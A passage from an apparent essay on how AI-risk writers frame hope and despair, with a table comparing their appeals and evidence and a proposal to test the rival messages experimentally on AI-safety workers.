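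Africa thought that longer timelines wouldn't end the despair, because people also dread the problems that would follow the immediate crisis. The world might manage a pause but fail at alignment, or solve alignment and fail at something else. Someone who gives humanity a 70% chance at each of four independent hurdles puts its chance of clearing them all at 24%. But the hurdles may not be independent. Governments that had already agreed on one treaty would probably find it easier to negotiate another, so 24% may be too low.

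### What they ask for, and how they know

| Who | What they ask of people | Grounds for hope | Basis for claims about morale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cotton-Barratt and Ord** | Seek great improvements as well as averting threats | The chance of such an improvement | They make none |
| **Yudkowsky in 2022** | Be honest about the odds and keep improving them | A lucky surprise that prepared people could use | His own experience |
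| **Ladish** | Look for ways to win | A way to win that someone may yet find | His own experience and one researcher's report |
| **Valentine** | Reconsider the focus on doom in 2028 | People's ability to cooperate | Years in the community, and conjecture |
| **MIRI since 2024** | Refuse superintelligence and press for a halt | Governments can stop its development | Judgement about audiences |
| **Roher** | Call politicians and support a treaty | The future is still open | His own anxiety |
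| **Wiblin** | Speak up and contact representatives | Politicians fear voters, and few people can build superintelligence | Polls on what people think, not on what moves them to act |
| **Africa** | Keep hoping through a dangerous time | Others may still do the right thing | His impression of colleagues |

None of these writers tested whether their way of talking about hope makes people work harder or longer. Their personal experience is still useful, because most experiments on hope and fear tested a single short message on members of the public, while Yudkowsky and Valentine were writing about people who had thought about extinction for years. But both mostly heard from people who had stayed in the community. People who left in despair, or never joined because the talk was too gloomy, are harder to count.

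Researchers could test the rival slogans on their intended audience, people who already work on AI risk. About 350 volunteers would be enough to reliably detect a difference of d = 0.3 between two groups. One group could read the case for dignity and the other the case for playing to one's outs, with reminders over several months. Researchers would record how much work the volunteers finished and how many quit. Yudkowsky's main fear was that hope would lead people to work hard on something that couldn't succeed, so reviewers could also judge the volunteers' plans without knowing which group each person was in.
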